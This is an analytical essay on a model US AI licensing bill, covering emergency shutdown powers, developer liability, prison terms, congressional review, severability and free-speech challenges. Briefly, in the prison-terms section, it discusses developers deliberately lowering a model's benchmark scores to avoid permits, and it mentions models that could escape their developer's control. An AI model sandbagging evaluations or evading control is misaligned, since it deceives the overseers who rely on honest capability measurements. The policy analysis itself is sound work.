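The FRONTIER Act, the House proposal that would require annual audits, would give the Commerce Secretary a third version of this power. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the Secretary could suspend a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, and for 90 days at a time after a full written finding. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

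| | The Act (2024) | AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | FRONTIER Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | The President, or the Administrator for a limited time | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Trigger | An AI-related national security risk | An incident that has already occurred | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| What it can stop | All frontier AI work | One company's models | One developer's training, deployment or internal use of a model |
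| Time limit | Two or six months for the Administrator, one year for the President | None | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days |

The Act differs most from the two later bills in its reach. Neither of them provides for a general moratorium or for sending guards into a data centre. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company would shut down its own model and keep the weights. The bill's list of possible orders covers models already running and does not mention training. But the bill says only that an order "may include" those actions, so an ambitious Secretary could try to go further.

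The timing in CAIP's proposal no longer looks unusual. Green-Lowe's two months for the Administrator is close to the FRONTIER Act's 45 days, and under that act the Commerce Secretary could continue after 45 days without the President's approval. CAIP also wanted the government to be able to act before a disaster, as the FRONTIER Act would allow. The AI Kill Switch Act would make officials wait for an incident. That would give companies more protection from a false alarm, but the government could act too late if the first incident was serious.

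Politico and Roll Call quoted the sponsors and AI safety groups on the AI Kill Switch Act but no libertarian opponent. Chilson's earlier complaints suggest what he might object to. In 2024 he listed a kill switch for cloud computing providers among the faults of SB 1047, and he disliked laws that let officials define their own terms, which this act lets them do every year. He would have fewer objections about seized buildings and federal marshals. Politico also noted a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" in American technology, because foreign governments were becoming wary of Washington's control over the AI models they used.

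Neither chamber appears to have voted on the AI Kill Switch Act. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

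## Civil liability and criminal penalties for developers

If an AI system did serious damage, the Act would have let victims sue its developer under rules that strongly favoured the victims. People who broke the Act's main rules could also have gone to prison. Writing in Reason, Chilson attacked the criminal penalties but did not mention the civil liability rules. Mowshowitz, who liked most of the bill, guessed that the prison terms were fine and that the civil rules went too far.

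### What a victim would have had to prove

The United States has no national law on who pays when AI causes harm, so liability depends on the state, as The Fulcrum's *Who's Responsible When AI Causes Harm?* explains. A victim would usually claim negligence and have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions), that it failed to take those precautions, and that this failure caused the damage.

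Section 14 of the Act, as Mowshowitz summarises it, would have removed most of those disputes. It gave developers a duty of care, making it hard for a company to argue that it owed nothing to a stranger who had never used its model. It also imposed strict liability, which is liability without proof of fault. American courts already apply this to a few dangerous activities, such as blasting. A demolition company that damages a neighbour's house has to pay even if it took every sensible precaution. Strict liability makes a duty of care largely redundant, but CAIP may have included both so that a victim who lost on one could try the other.

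The Act ruled out two defences, one of which was that the developer had been unable to foresee the model's misalignment. In a negligence case, that would often be the developer's best argument. Mowshowitz had little sympathy for it, and said that a developer who did not foresee misalignment ought to stop right there.

A developer also could not use the model's open-source status as a defense. If a company published a model's weights, and a stranger removed the safety training and used the model to attack a hospital, the company could have been liable. Without this rule, a company could avoid responsibility for a dangerous model by giving it away. But a university laboratory that publishes a model for free, unlike a company that charges for one, has no sales income to spend on insurance. Some projects that could have obtained a permit might still have decided that publishing was too risky.

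The Act made an exception for "bona fide error", or honest mistakes, but Mowshowitz does not explain how far it went. Under federal debt-collection law, which uses the same phrase, a company has to show that it did not intend the violation and had reasonable procedures to prevent it. If CAIP meant the same, the exception would have brought back some of the argument about fault, and the developer would have had to prove that it took care. The exception presumably did not excuse misalignment merely because the developer did not expect it, since that would have cancelled the rule about foresight.

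Victims would have had a private right of action, so they could have sued the developer themselves. The government would have had a public right of action, which would have helped when victims lacked the money or evidence to sue. Courts could also have awarded punitive damages, which punish the defendant and are added to the victim's compensation. The Supreme Court has suggested that when compensation is already large, the Constitution may limit punitive damages to about the same amount, so a developer that owed $1 billion in compensation could still have owed about another $1 billion in punitive damages.

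Green-Lowe's past as a litigator helps explain why section 14 was so thorough. He said he had tried to close loopholes in the model legislation so that future litigators could enforce it.

### A billion-dollar fire

The Act also imposed joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the full damages from any one of the responsible defendants. That defendant can then normally try to recover a share from the others.

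In a hypothetical case, a farmer uses an AI model to manage the burning of crop stubble. A plug-in from a small software firm connects the model to equipment in the field. One evening the plug-in reports the wrong wind speed, the farmer goes to bed, and the model fails to follow an instruction to stop at dusk. The fire destroys $1 billion worth of neighbouring homes. The plug-in firm can pay $10 million, including its insurance, the farmer can pay $2 million, and the model's developer can pay the full amount.

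Suppose that the homeowners sue for negligence, and a jury puts 60% of the blame on the plug-in firm, 30% on the developer and 10% on the farmer. In Texas, a defendant who is no more than half to blame generally pays only its own share. The developer would pay $300 million, and the homeowners would get $312 million in all. In California, they could collect all their economic losses from any negligent defendant, so the developer would have to cover the gap. But if the jury decided that the developer had taken reasonable care, it would pay nothing in either state. (The homeowners might also claim that the model was a defective product, but courts disagree about when software counts as a product.)

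Under the Act, the homeowners would have had to prove that the model helped cause the fire, but not that its developer was careless. They could then have collected the whole billion from the developer, unless the exception for honest mistakes applied. The table shows the case where the exception did not apply and the other two defendants paid all they could.

| Rule | Developer pays | Plug-in firm pays | Farmer pays | Homeowners' unpaid loss |
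|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, developer not at fault | $0 | $10 million | $2 million | $988 million |
| Negligence, developer 30% at fault, separate shares | $300 million | $10 million | $2 million | $688 million |
| Negligence, developer 30% at fault, joint and several | $988 million | $10 million | $2 million | $0 |
| The Act, whether or not the developer was at fault | $988 million | $10 million | $2 million | $0 |

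Making a careful developer pay almost 99% of the damages seems harsh, but otherwise the homeowners would bear nearly all of the loss, and they had even less control over the model. Green-Lowe defended joint liability in 2025, saying that without it developers could delegate responsibility for their misconduct to "under-capitalized business partners". The rule would also have given developers a reason to check who was building on their models. Some would probably have refused to work with small firms that could not pay their share of the damages, which would have been hard on start-ups.

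A more basic limit on liability is that a court cannot collect money a company does not have. A catastrophe that killed millions of people would bankrupt any AI developer, so the threat of lawsuits does least to deter the disasters CAIP most feared. The Act partly dealt with this by letting the agency require insurance. An article in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, likewise gives tort law, which lets people sue over injuries, an "important, albeit subsidiary, role" in governing frontier AI.

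Green-Lowe also saw lawsuits as a supplement to regulation. He argued that officials would never know everything a company knew about its own model. A company that might have to pay for a catastrophe would have a reason to act on its private knowledge, even after receiving a permit. This is a good argument for some liability alongside permits, though it does not require the strictest form of every rule.

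The Future of Life Institute (2026) has also proposed liability rules for developers. Its model bill for state legislatures, published in July 2026, would declare the development and release of frontier models an "abnormally dangerous activity", the legal category that covers blasting. Frontier developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, jointly and severally with any other frontier developer in the chain of development. According to the institute's one-page summary (Future of Life Institute, 2026), the bill would also bar forced arbitration and cancel contracts that made others cover a developer's losses. In the fire case, the developer could not have used its contract with the plug-in firm to pass its losses on to that firm.

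### Prison terms

Section 15 dealt with crimes. It made five kinds of conduct felonies, with prison terms that Mowshowitz gives as 10 to 25 years:

- ignoring an emergency order and failing to take steps within one's power to comply
- training a model after the agency had refused a permit
- knowingly breaking the conditions of a permit
- knowingly making false statements in an application
- fraudulently claiming an intention to take safety precautions

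Four others were misdemeanours, with terms of six months to a year, plus fines:

- using or improving a frontier model without a permit
- recklessness about the Act's requirements that led to a failure
- knowingly submitting an incomplete or misleading application
- deliberately lowering a model's benchmark score to escape scrutiny

The main reply to critics is that nobody could have committed one of these felonies through an honest mistake. The government would have had to prove that the defendant knew about the rule or openly defied it, and Mowshowitz expected that only people who deserved prison would have reason to fear it. This reply is convincing for lying on an application. But the need to prove intent also limits the fifth felony, since a company that sincerely promised a precaution and later dropped it would not have committed fraud. Green-Lowe complained in 2025 that OpenAI had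 faced no financial consequences for abandoning its promise to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research. Even if OpenAI had made that promise in a permit application, prosecutors would have had to show that it never meant to keep it.

The reply is weaker for the felonies that involve disobeying officials. An engineer who kept working because an emergency order seemed unlawful would have knowingly defied that order. The same goes for someone who knowingly broke a trivial permit condition. Mowshowitz accepted that such an engineer might not deserve a decade in prison and hoped that prosecutors would go after the people in charge instead, but he pointed to nothing in the Act that would have required them to do so.

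CAIP's range of prison sentences was high but not unheard of compared with existing federal penalties, and the comparison was harshest for lying. Lying to a federal agency usually carries up to five years in prison, deliberately running a nuclear reactor without a licence up to ten, and deliberately breaking export controls, which apply to advanced AI chips, up to 20. Mowshowitz does not say whether ten years was a compulsory minimum. If it was, CAIP's range was much more severe than these maximums.

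Congress is now considering prison for one of the same offences. According to PolicyRisk, H.R. 9925, a House bill whose emergency powers match those of the FRONTIER Act, would punish wilful violations of an AI emergency order with up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. That ten-year maximum equals the low end of CAIP's range. The bill also allows civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, which might deter a large company more than prison terms that only its employees could serve.

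### The incentive not to apply

Mowshowitz noticed that the Act punished developers more heavily for training a model after being refused permission than for training one without applying. By his figures, the penalty was at least ten years in prison after a refusal and at most one year for a developer who never applied, so a developer who expected a refusal would have been safer not applying.

CAIP may have reasoned that someone who had never applied for a permit might not have known they needed one, while someone who had been refused certainly knew. That would justify a light penalty for ignorance, but the Act could have made knowingly training without a permit a felony and kept the misdemeanour for everyone else. Mowshowitz wanted harsher treatment for people who knowingly improved a frontier model without permission, though he thought merely using one was different.

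He also thought that sabotaging a benchmark should be a felony. The Act would have required permits for a model that scored 80% on a listed test, so a developer could have avoided applying by making its model perform badly on purpose. The developer would then have faced a year in prison for hiding the model's abilities, but ten or more for lying about them in an application. Jules Robins likewise complained of "relatively light punishments for some violations that could well be pivotal". Chilson gave no indication that some critics sympathetic to the Act thought it too lenient.

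### Single chips and reluctant officials

Moving a chip without the required form would be a crime under the Act, and Chilson wrote in Reason that agency employees could also face prosecution for "willfully and intentionally" refusing to perform their duties. Mowshowitz's list includes neither offence, but he skipped some of the Act's crimes because they looked standard to him.

The model act almost certainly contained the chip rule. Chilson quoted the verbs "buy, sell, gift, receive, trade, or transport", and Green-Lowe did not dispute the claim in his letter. The penalty is less certain, because Chilson paraphrased it and did not say whether a person had to know about the form. If not, a courier who carried a sealed box could have broken the law. CAIP had a reason to count single chips, since a developer could otherwise have built up a large stock through small purchases, but that hardly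 justifies prosecuting someone over one missing form. The 2025 revision required reports only from wholesalers.

The clause about officials is probably real too, for the same reasons. It is less strange than it sounds, because federal tax law already allows up to five years in prison for a revenue officer who deliberately fails to do the job in order to defeat the law. CAIP's clause might have worried an Administrator who wanted to ignore the Act. But the Justice Department decides whom to prosecute, and it would be unlikely to charge officials for following the current President's policy. The greater danger is that a later administration could have charged employees for following an earlier one's policy.

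### The 2025 revision

According to Green-Lowe, the revision kept joint and several liability for developers, plug-in makers and users who together caused a catastrophe. The federal government could sue when a model created a major security risk. The revision made private suits much harder by limiting them to groups of people who had suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damages. Mowshowitz mentions no such minimum in the 2024 text. The homeowners in the invented case would just have qualified, but if the fire had destroyed only $900 million worth of homes, they would have had to rely on other law.

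The revision may also have dropped strict liability. The Center for AI Policy announced that it would set out "a standard of care", a term from negligence law, and Green-Lowe spoke of holding developers accountable for "foreseeable consequences". Neither mentioned strict liability or punitive damages. If the revision made developers liable only for carelessness, that change was a bigger concession than the $1 billion minimum, because a careful developer would have owed nothing for the fire.

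It is unclear whether the revised bill kept the prison terms. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy listed "civil and criminal liability measures" among the Act's main provisions, but its 2025 announcement mentioned only liability for damages. This suggests only weakly that the Center dropped the criminal penalties, because its web page summary of the 2024 Act also omitted them, even though that Act included them. The revised bill would have needed some penalty for companies that released a model without a permit, though a large fine might have been enough.

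## Whether Congress and the courts could have checked the agency

Congress usually leaves the details of a law to an agency, which issues rules to fill them in. These rules bind people much as a statute does, so US law provides two main checks on them. Congress can cancel a rule, and people harmed by it can ask a court to strike it down. When Chilson first attacked the Act, he quoted part of section 6, which he thought was an attempt to get around both checks in "a mere six paragraphs". He repeated the charge in Reason, and Green-Lowe did not dispute that part of the article in his letter.

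The Act did include some checks. The agency had to report to Congress every year, and its senior officials could not own AI stocks, have worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years, or lobby for three years after leaving. These rules would have helped stop AI companies from capturing the agency, but would have done little for a company that thought the agency was too strict.

### Cancelling a rule

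The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress cancel a new rule by passing a resolution of disapproval. The President can veto the resolution, and Congress then needs a two-thirds vote in each house to override it. Rules with large economic effects normally take effect only after 60 days, which gives Congress time to review them. CAIP's bill let the Administrator skip the wait by notifying Congress that this was "necessary to reduce or contain a major security risk", but it preserved Congress's power to disapprove the rule.

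Chilson said in Reason that the bill tried to "exempt the administrator from the Congressional Review Act". That is wrong, because Congress could still have cancelled an urgent rule after it took effect. CAIP borrowed most of the clause on urgent rules from the Act itself, a 1996 law that already lets rules take effect early in an emergency or for national security. But the Act has the President make that decision, by executive order, while CAIP's bill gave it to the Administrator.

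Mowshowitz considered the shortcut reasonable, partly because he believed a company could ask a court whether a major security risk existed. He was probably mistaken about court review, since the 1996 law bars courts from reviewing determinations made under it. A company could still have challenged the rule itself in court.

The next clause is harder to defend. Once Congress has cancelled a rule, the agency may not issue another that is "substantially the same" unless a later law allows it. Under CAIP's bill, a new rule was different enough if it changed at least one important threshold or consequence by 20%. If Congress had cancelled a rule with a $1 million fine, the agency could have issued the same rule with a fine of $800,000 or $1.2 million. If the agency declared the new version urgent, it would have taken effect at once, and Congress would have had to begin again, probably facing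 a veto from the President who appointed the Administrator. A 20% change is also small for a compute threshold, given that the European and American thresholds of 2024 differed by a factor of ten.

CAIP's stated reason was that AI changes quickly, so two rules may look alike and still be substantially different. It had some grounds for concern, because the 1996 law does not define "substantially the same" and a cautious agency may give up on a subject. The Labor Department has never replaced the workplace ergonomics standard that Congress cancelled in 2001. But other agencies have replaced cancelled regulations without a 20% rule. In 2017, Congress cancelled a Securities and Exchange Commission rule on oil and mining companies' payments to foreign governments, and the commission issued a rewritten version in 2020.

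Mowshowitz defended much of section 6, but he called this clause "shenanigans", said Chilson had a strong point and wanted CAIP to delete the clause. He suggested instead that an agency should warn Congress when a new rule might resemble a cancelled one. Congress could then send the rule back, or accept it if an election or a small change had removed the objection.

The clause also cites the wrong subsection of the 1996 law, one that defines a date for counting days. Elsewhere in section 6, the reference to the emergency powers is also wrong.

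### Decisions too big for an agency

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it can make decisions of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in 2022, when it ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency could not rely on a little-used clause of the Clean Air Act to move the country's electricity generation away from coal.

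CAIP wrote a paragraph to satisfy this doctrine. In that paragraph, Congress would have stated that it intended the agency to reduce the major security risks of advanced, general-purpose AI by "any and all of the methods described in this Act". Officials could decide which safety measures were necessary, and courts were to interpret the Act broadly.

Chilson listed the paragraph among the clauses that he said bypassed Congress and the courts. Mowshowitz disliked its tone and thought CAIP wanted to give the agency as much freedom as possible until Congress passed another law. But he did not believe Congress could keep up with AI by settling each detail itself. A reader of his review explained the paragraph more simply, as a way to show judges that Congress did intend to grant such broad powers.

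CAIP's position is stronger here. The doctrine is supposed to keep major decisions with Congress, and Congress would be making such a decision by passing the Act. *Governing AI R&D*, a legal analysis by Alex Mark and Aaron Scher, concludes that the doctrine would require new legislation before an agency could license AI models. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) welcomes the broad rule-making powers in a House discussion draft on AI, because without them a company such as xAI can comply with California's law by publishing a cursory safety document. But he warns that courts have become sceptical of agencies that read their powers broadly, and he would rather Congress spelled out how officials can enforce the audits.

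CAIP's paragraph on reading the Act broadly would probably have achieved less than either side expected. Judges look for permission to use a particular power, and a general instruction does not supply it. If the agency had claimed a right to break up Google, the paragraph would not have helped, because the Act did not describe breaking up companies.

### Making rules stricter and making them looser

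A court can normally set aside a rule as arbitrary if the agency ignored an important problem or cannot explain its decision. The Act set a much harder test for challenges to any rule that made a definition or scoring criterion stricter. A court could weaken or cancel such a rule only on "clear and convincing evidence" that doing so would not pose major security risks, or that the Administrator had exceeded the agency's authority. This standard is well above the "more likely than not" standard used in ordinary civil cases, but below the one for a criminal conviction.

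Suppose the agency lowered the benchmark score for the high-concern tier from 80% to 60% without giving a good reason. A developer would have a strong case against the change under ordinary law. Under the Act, however, it would have had to show that leaving models with scores between 60% and 80% in the lower tier posed no major security risk, or argue that an unexplained rule exceeded the agency's authority. Chilson accused SB 1047 of making developers prove a negative, a criticism that applies better to this clause.

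Mowshowitz first thought a judge would laugh at the clause, but Gemini, which he consulted, predicted that courts would respect it. That prediction was probably mostly right, because Congress often sets the standard by which courts review agencies, although no statute can stop courts from hearing a constitutional claim. Mowshowitz did not love the clause, but he noted that it covered only stricter rules and thought the two exceptions reasonable.

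The clause is worse because it covers only stricter rules. A developer challenging a new rule as too strict would have faced the harder test, while a campaign group challenging one as too lax would have faced the ordinary test. CAIP could argue that wrongly loosening a rule might cause a catastrophe, while wrongly tightening one might cause only delay. That would justify asking judges to be cautious, but it is a poor reason to protect a rule that the agency cannot explain.

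Chilson also objected to a "one-way ratchet", which let the Administrator update rules but made it hard to "weaken or loosen" them. He saw this as a way to insulate the agency from future administrations. It would have slowed a new President who wanted to relax the rules, though perhaps not by much, since an agency already has to give reasons for reversing a rule. The Act would have added a requirement for formal findings.

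Congress has used a stricter ratchet for household appliances. Since 1987, federal law has generally forbidden the Energy Department from weakening their efficiency standards. This rule does little harm because old standards become easier to meet as manufacturers get better at making efficient appliances. A compute threshold, by contrast, covers more ordinary models as chips get cheaper, so a regulator will often have a good reason to raise it.

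### Fees and fines

According to Chilson, the agency would have funded itself from the fees and fines it imposed. He argues that this would have given officials a reason to impose them and reduced Congress's control of the agency's budget. He does not quote the funding clause, and Mowshowitz's summary covers only the application fees.

Funding a regulator through fees is normal. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, and drug companies pay for much of the Food and Drug Administration's work. But Congress still votes each year on what those agencies may spend. If CAIP's agency could have spent its income without such a vote, Congress would have lost the threat of a budget cut, which is easier to use than a resolution that the President can veto. The arrangement would probably have been lawful, because in May 2024 the Supreme Court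 upheld the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding, which does not depend on an annual vote.

Chilson's objection to the fines is stronger. Fines normally go to the Treasury, so the officials who impose them gain nothing for their agency. The Act let CAIP's agency pay 150% of the usual base salary for many posts, so its staff would have been expensive. It would also have collected no application fees from research projects, open-source projects or fast-track applicants. Its officials would therefore have been tempted to look for large companies to fine. CAIP could have avoided the problem by sending the fines to the Treasury and letting the agency keep only the fees.

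### If a court struck down part of the Act

Most large bills contain a severability clause, which keeps the rest of the law in force if a court finds one part unconstitutional. The clause is usually a sentence or two, but CAIP wrote three paragraphs, beginning with a warning that "even a short interruption in the enforcement of this Act" could allow catastrophic harm. The rest of the Act would have survived a ruling against one part unless keeping it would be "counterproductive" for reducing major security risks. If striking down a part would leave the Act ineffective, courts were to amend that part so that it reduced those risks "to the maximum extent permitted by the Constitution".

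Matt Mittelsteadt said the clause came close to declaring that "AI is too scary to follow the constitution" and that courts therefore could not strike down the law. Mowshowitz had skipped the clause because he assumed it was standard. When he first read it, he thought it looked bad, but on reflection he decided it was good law that might need some rewording. He read the opening as a statement of purpose that could well be true. He thought the middle paragraph was weaker than a standard clause, because it let a court strike down more of the Act if the remainder would do harm. He thought the last paragraph let judges carry out what Congress had intended as far as the Constitution allowed.

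Mittelsteadt misreads the clause's instructions to judges. The clause was written for cases where courts found parts of the Act unconstitutional, and it required them to stay within the Constitution when they repaired the Act. But the clause's instruction to amend the law is a serious fault. The Supreme Court sometimes cuts words from a statute or reads them narrowly, but it has repeatedly refused to rewrite one to make it constitutional, because writing laws is Congress's job.

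In 2012, the Supreme Court upheld the requirement to buy health insurance because it could treat the penalty for going without as a tax. Mowshowitz imagined that the court had decided otherwise, and said it would be good if judges could then turn the penalty into a tax, as long as Congress had authorised this in advance. That would let unelected judges impose a tax that Congress had not passed. He acknowledged that the legal system does not allow this by default, and wondered whether he was misunderstanding something.

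AI would have raised the same difficulty. Suppose a court ruled that the agency could not stop a developer from publishing a model's weights. An ordinary severability clause would remove that restriction and leave the other permits in place. Under CAIP's clause, the court would first have considered whether the other permits now did more harm than good, perhaps because companies would publish their models to escape the deployment rules. It might then have had to devise a milder restriction, such as a delay before publication. Judges have no special knowledge of which delay would make a catastrophe less likely. Most would probably have struck down the restriction and left the rest to Congress, so the clause would have given critics an effective talking point while doing little for safety.

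### Was the permit system a prior restraint?

Will Duffield objected to a central feature of the Act. A prior restraint stops someone from speaking or publishing before a court has found what they want to say unlawful. American courts presume that such restraints violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the government said publication would harm national security.

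Mowshowitz did not answer the legal argument. He guessed that Duffield came from Cato or Reason, and complained that libertarian critics raise false alarms about every bill. He wanted critics to distinguish bills that courts would plainly reject from those that were merely doubtful, preferably by giving probabilities. That request was fair, but Duffield's charge deserved a better reply.

An AI model is a machine that produces text, so a licence for one has something in common with both a licence to publish a newspaper, which would plainly be unconstitutional, and a licence to run a nuclear reactor, which raises no question of free speech.

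The closest precedents are about computer code. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it, but export rules treated encryption software as a weapon and required a licence. He argued that the code was a way of communicating with other scientists. A district court agreed, and so did a federal appeals court in 1999. The appeals court's ruling did not extend to object code, the version a machine runs, and it never became binding precedent. Other appeals courts then ruled, in *Junger v. Daley* and *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, that the First Amendment protects code, but that the government has more freedom to regulate what code does than what it expresses.

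Mark and Scher conclude from these cases that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, because engineers write, read and discuss them. They think it probably does not protect the weights, which are more like object code because people don't use trillions of numbers to explain ideas to each other. They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose plans are partly artistic but whose fire exits the city can still regulate. They admit the comparison is imperfect because a skyscraper does not produce speech, and a model's function is hard to separate from its expression.

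Duffield's side can reply that the government may not avoid the First Amendment by regulating the equipment people use to communicate. In 1983, the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the paper and ink newspapers used. Requiring a permit for a chatbot could likewise restrict what its users can read.

Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, develops this argument for TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank. He relies on Americans' right to receive information, including foreign propaganda, from almost any source. In *Thomas v. Collins* (1945), the Supreme Court struck down a Texas law that required a licence to recruit workers to a union, partly because workers had a right to hear the organiser. He also relies on the right to editorial control, which he says AI companies exercise, as newspapers do, when they choose training data and decide what a model should refuse to say.

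Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In 2025, a Florida court refused to dismiss a case against Character.AI, whose chatbot had exchanged messages with a teenager just before he killed himself. The judge wrote that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". Barthold calls the ruling a mistake. The case later settled. Other courts have protected AI content that people publish. FIRE (2026), a free speech group, cites a federal court that struck down California's law on election deepfakes.

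Mark and Scher partly agree with Barthold. They think the First Amendment probably protects text that a person produces with a model, because the model is a tool for that person's speech. They doubt that it protects the model as a speaker in its own right. They also reject the idea that an audience is enough to create speech, since the sound of a falling tree isn't speech even if someone hears it.

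These arguments apply most strongly to laws about what a chatbot may say, which are the laws Barthold mainly discusses. CAIP's panels would instead have asked whether a model could spread by itself, help with a cyberattack or escape its developer's control. A permit to release a model is closer to speech than a permit to train one, so the deployment permit that CAIP kept in its 2025 revision was more vulnerable to these arguments than the training permit.

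Mark and Scher think a licensing system would probably survive even if the First Amendment did protect models. They distinguish a classic prior restraint, such as an order not to publish a document, from an administrative one, such as an agency's procedure for approving a product. They apply the stricter test for classic restraints to secrecy rules for AI research, which the government could justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They expect ordinary limits on agency rule-making to be a bigger obstacle to licensing than the First Amendment, because the required procedures may be too slow for AI. This concern gives some support to the shortcuts in section 6.

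But the Act's procedures were weak. In 1965, the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film licensing system because it put the burden of going to court on the cinema and did not guarantee a quick decision. In 1988, it struck down a city's permit system for newspaper vending boxes because it gave the mayor too much discretion. CAIP's panels could miss their 60-day target, had no pass mark, and could consider the applicant's reputation. If a court decided that releasing a model was a form of speech, it could easily have found the same faults in the Act. Duffield was wrong to treat the question as settled, but parts of the permit system would have been at serious risk of being struck down.

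A firm deadline and more fixed requirements, which Mowshowitz also wanted, would have made the Act easier to defend. The drawback for the agency is that a company that met fixed requirements would have had a much stronger claim to a legal entitlement than one that merely scored well with a panel. Someone with such an entitlement can demand a fair hearing before losing it, which is why Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to say exactly what a developer is entitled to and when.

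Both sides of this argument have an interest in the outcome. TechFreedom usually opposes new technology regulation. Scher works for MIRI, which wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI development. Mark wrote most of the paper as a fellow of another organisation. On its page for the retitled version, Mark's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), MIRI describes the paper as a starting point on a complex subject outside the expertise of the team that supervised it.

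The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 gave libertarians a new example. The Cato Institute, the think tank Duffield spoke for in 2024, argued that such controls can affect free speech far more than official pressure over particular statements. Bullock, who supports federal regulation of AI, objected that Anthropic had received no due process and concluded that Congress should write a proper law.

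Section 6 would have made the Act's rules unusually hard to overturn, but companies could have read them. By contrast, the Trump administration completed its voluntary framework for frontier models in early August 2026 and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress. A developer can hardly ask a judge to review an unpublished framework, and the government can argue that there is nothing to review because the framework is nominally voluntary.

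## Whether one group's draft speaks for the wider movement

Chilson and Weiss-Blatt used the Act mainly to argue that other AI safety groups want roughly what CAIP wanted but are less open about it. There is a fair amount of evidence that other groups shared CAIP's aims, but much less that they hid them.

The Act shows what other groups wanted only if they had some connection to it. They might have helped write it, controlled the people who did, endorsed it, or shared a plan in which mild bills such as SB 1047 prepared the way for something like it. Without such a connection, the Act is good evidence about CAIP, but the aims of CAIS or the Future of Life Institute have to be judged by what those groups wrote and did.

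### Shared staff and donors

CAIP and CAIS had employees in common. Jakub Kraus, CAIP's chief operating officer in 2023, had also done research for CAIS. Tristan Williams had worked for both CAIS and Connor Leahy's company Conjecture before becoming a research fellow at CAIP. One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants within the effective altruism movement, worked at CAIP until February 2024. Green-Lowe was a long-standing effective altruist too, but he had made his career outside the movement. The groups hired from the same small circle, but there is no sign that CAIS helped draft the act.

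Open Philanthropy funded CAIS, as Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* reported, but it turned CAIP down in 2025, according to *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, a September 2025 post by a former CAIP employee. ("AIS" means AI safety.) Politico named Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants together as backers of the two groups, which could suggest that both funded both groups. The post also reports that Open Philanthropy's public records show only one grant to a lobbying group of CAIP's legal type. That grant went to Americans for Responsible Innovation in August 2024 and was worth $3 million, according to *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead*. Green-Lowe associated that group with moderate bills, such as those providing more money for voluntary federal standards.

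CAIP's known institutional money came from funds linked to Jaan Tallinn. One of them, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also supported the lobbying arm of CAIS and the youth-led group Encode, both of which sponsored SB 1047. Critics would need evidence such as a grant that depended on the Act's contents to show that these funders controlled the drafting, and nobody has produced any.

Critics who want to show that the movement promoted licensing quietly have better evidence than the Act, which CAIP published under its own name. That evidence is unrelated to CAIP. Politico reported that until late 2023 the movement's funders mostly avoided direct lobbying, and instead paid for AI staff in Congress and gave money to think tanks. Open Philanthropy gave more than $15 million in 2023 to the RAND Corporation, which helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. Open Philanthropy also funded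 the Horizon programme, which had an AI fellow in Senator Blumenthal's office. The office had just announced a licensing plan, and the fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Critics would still have to show that the fellow influenced the plan.

### Endorsement and silence

No other AI safety organisation is known to have endorsed or disowned the Act. This silence is weak evidence of their views, since organisations rarely comment on a draft with no sponsor. A group might have kept quiet because it agreed with the draft, was embarrassed by it, or had not read it.

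Mowshowitz supported most of the bill, but he spoke only for himself. A government relations specialist who praised CAIP's team in 2025 added that the team had not "pushed for their model legislation".

People inside the movement also objected before the Act came out. When CAIP introduced itself in 2023, its plans caused an argument on a forum where AI risk is a frequent subject. One commenter complained that CAIP and several similar groups were promoting rules that would destroy things many members valued, and were playing down the costs. The commenter no longer trusted policy proposals from organisations the movement funded. Another member, who thought a catastrophe likely, disagreed with much of this but felt little responsibility to coordinate public messaging with others in the field. The complaint gives Chilson some support, since it came from an insider and covered more groups than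 CAIP. But the public disagreement suggests that members had no agreed plan.

### What other groups asked for

Weiss-Blatt's list of similar proposals is stronger evidence of shared aims than any of the staff or funding ties. It also makes it harder to argue that those aims were concealed, because the proposals she found were public.

*A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, went further than the Act by calling for a 20-year pause, far longer than anything CAIP proposed. Its supporters are open about backing it. In the discussion of *Stop donating to AI safety research*, one person linked to it as a statement of their own views, along with a defence of an international halt.

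The Future of Life Institute and the International Center for Future Generations both set their limits at 10^25 FLOP, ten times the compute at which the Act's duties began. The Future of Life Institute noted that its rules would cover fewer than ten existing systems. The European Union was using the same limit, so the limit is poor evidence of extremism. The rules each group wanted above it matter more. The ban on open release that Techdirt quotes from the International Center for Future Generations was stricter than the Act, at least as written, because the Act let developers of open models apply for a permit.

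Gladstone AI's plan, like the Act, raises the possibility of prison, and CAIP itself publicized the link between the two documents. But Gladstone wrote its plan for the US government, so the plan is poor evidence of a philanthropic movement's hidden aims.

The most useful example for Chilson is CAIS's proposal to ban open-source models above 10^23 FLOP, because CAIS also sponsored SB 1047. Unlike most of her other examples, Weiss-Blatt summarizes this one without quoting it. If her summary is accurate, CAIS had asked for a ban at a thousandth of the compute threshold in the bill it later sponsored, and the bill did not ban open models. That would support Chilson's suspicion that the sponsors of SB 1047 wanted more than the bill contained, and he could have made that argument without mentioning CAIP.

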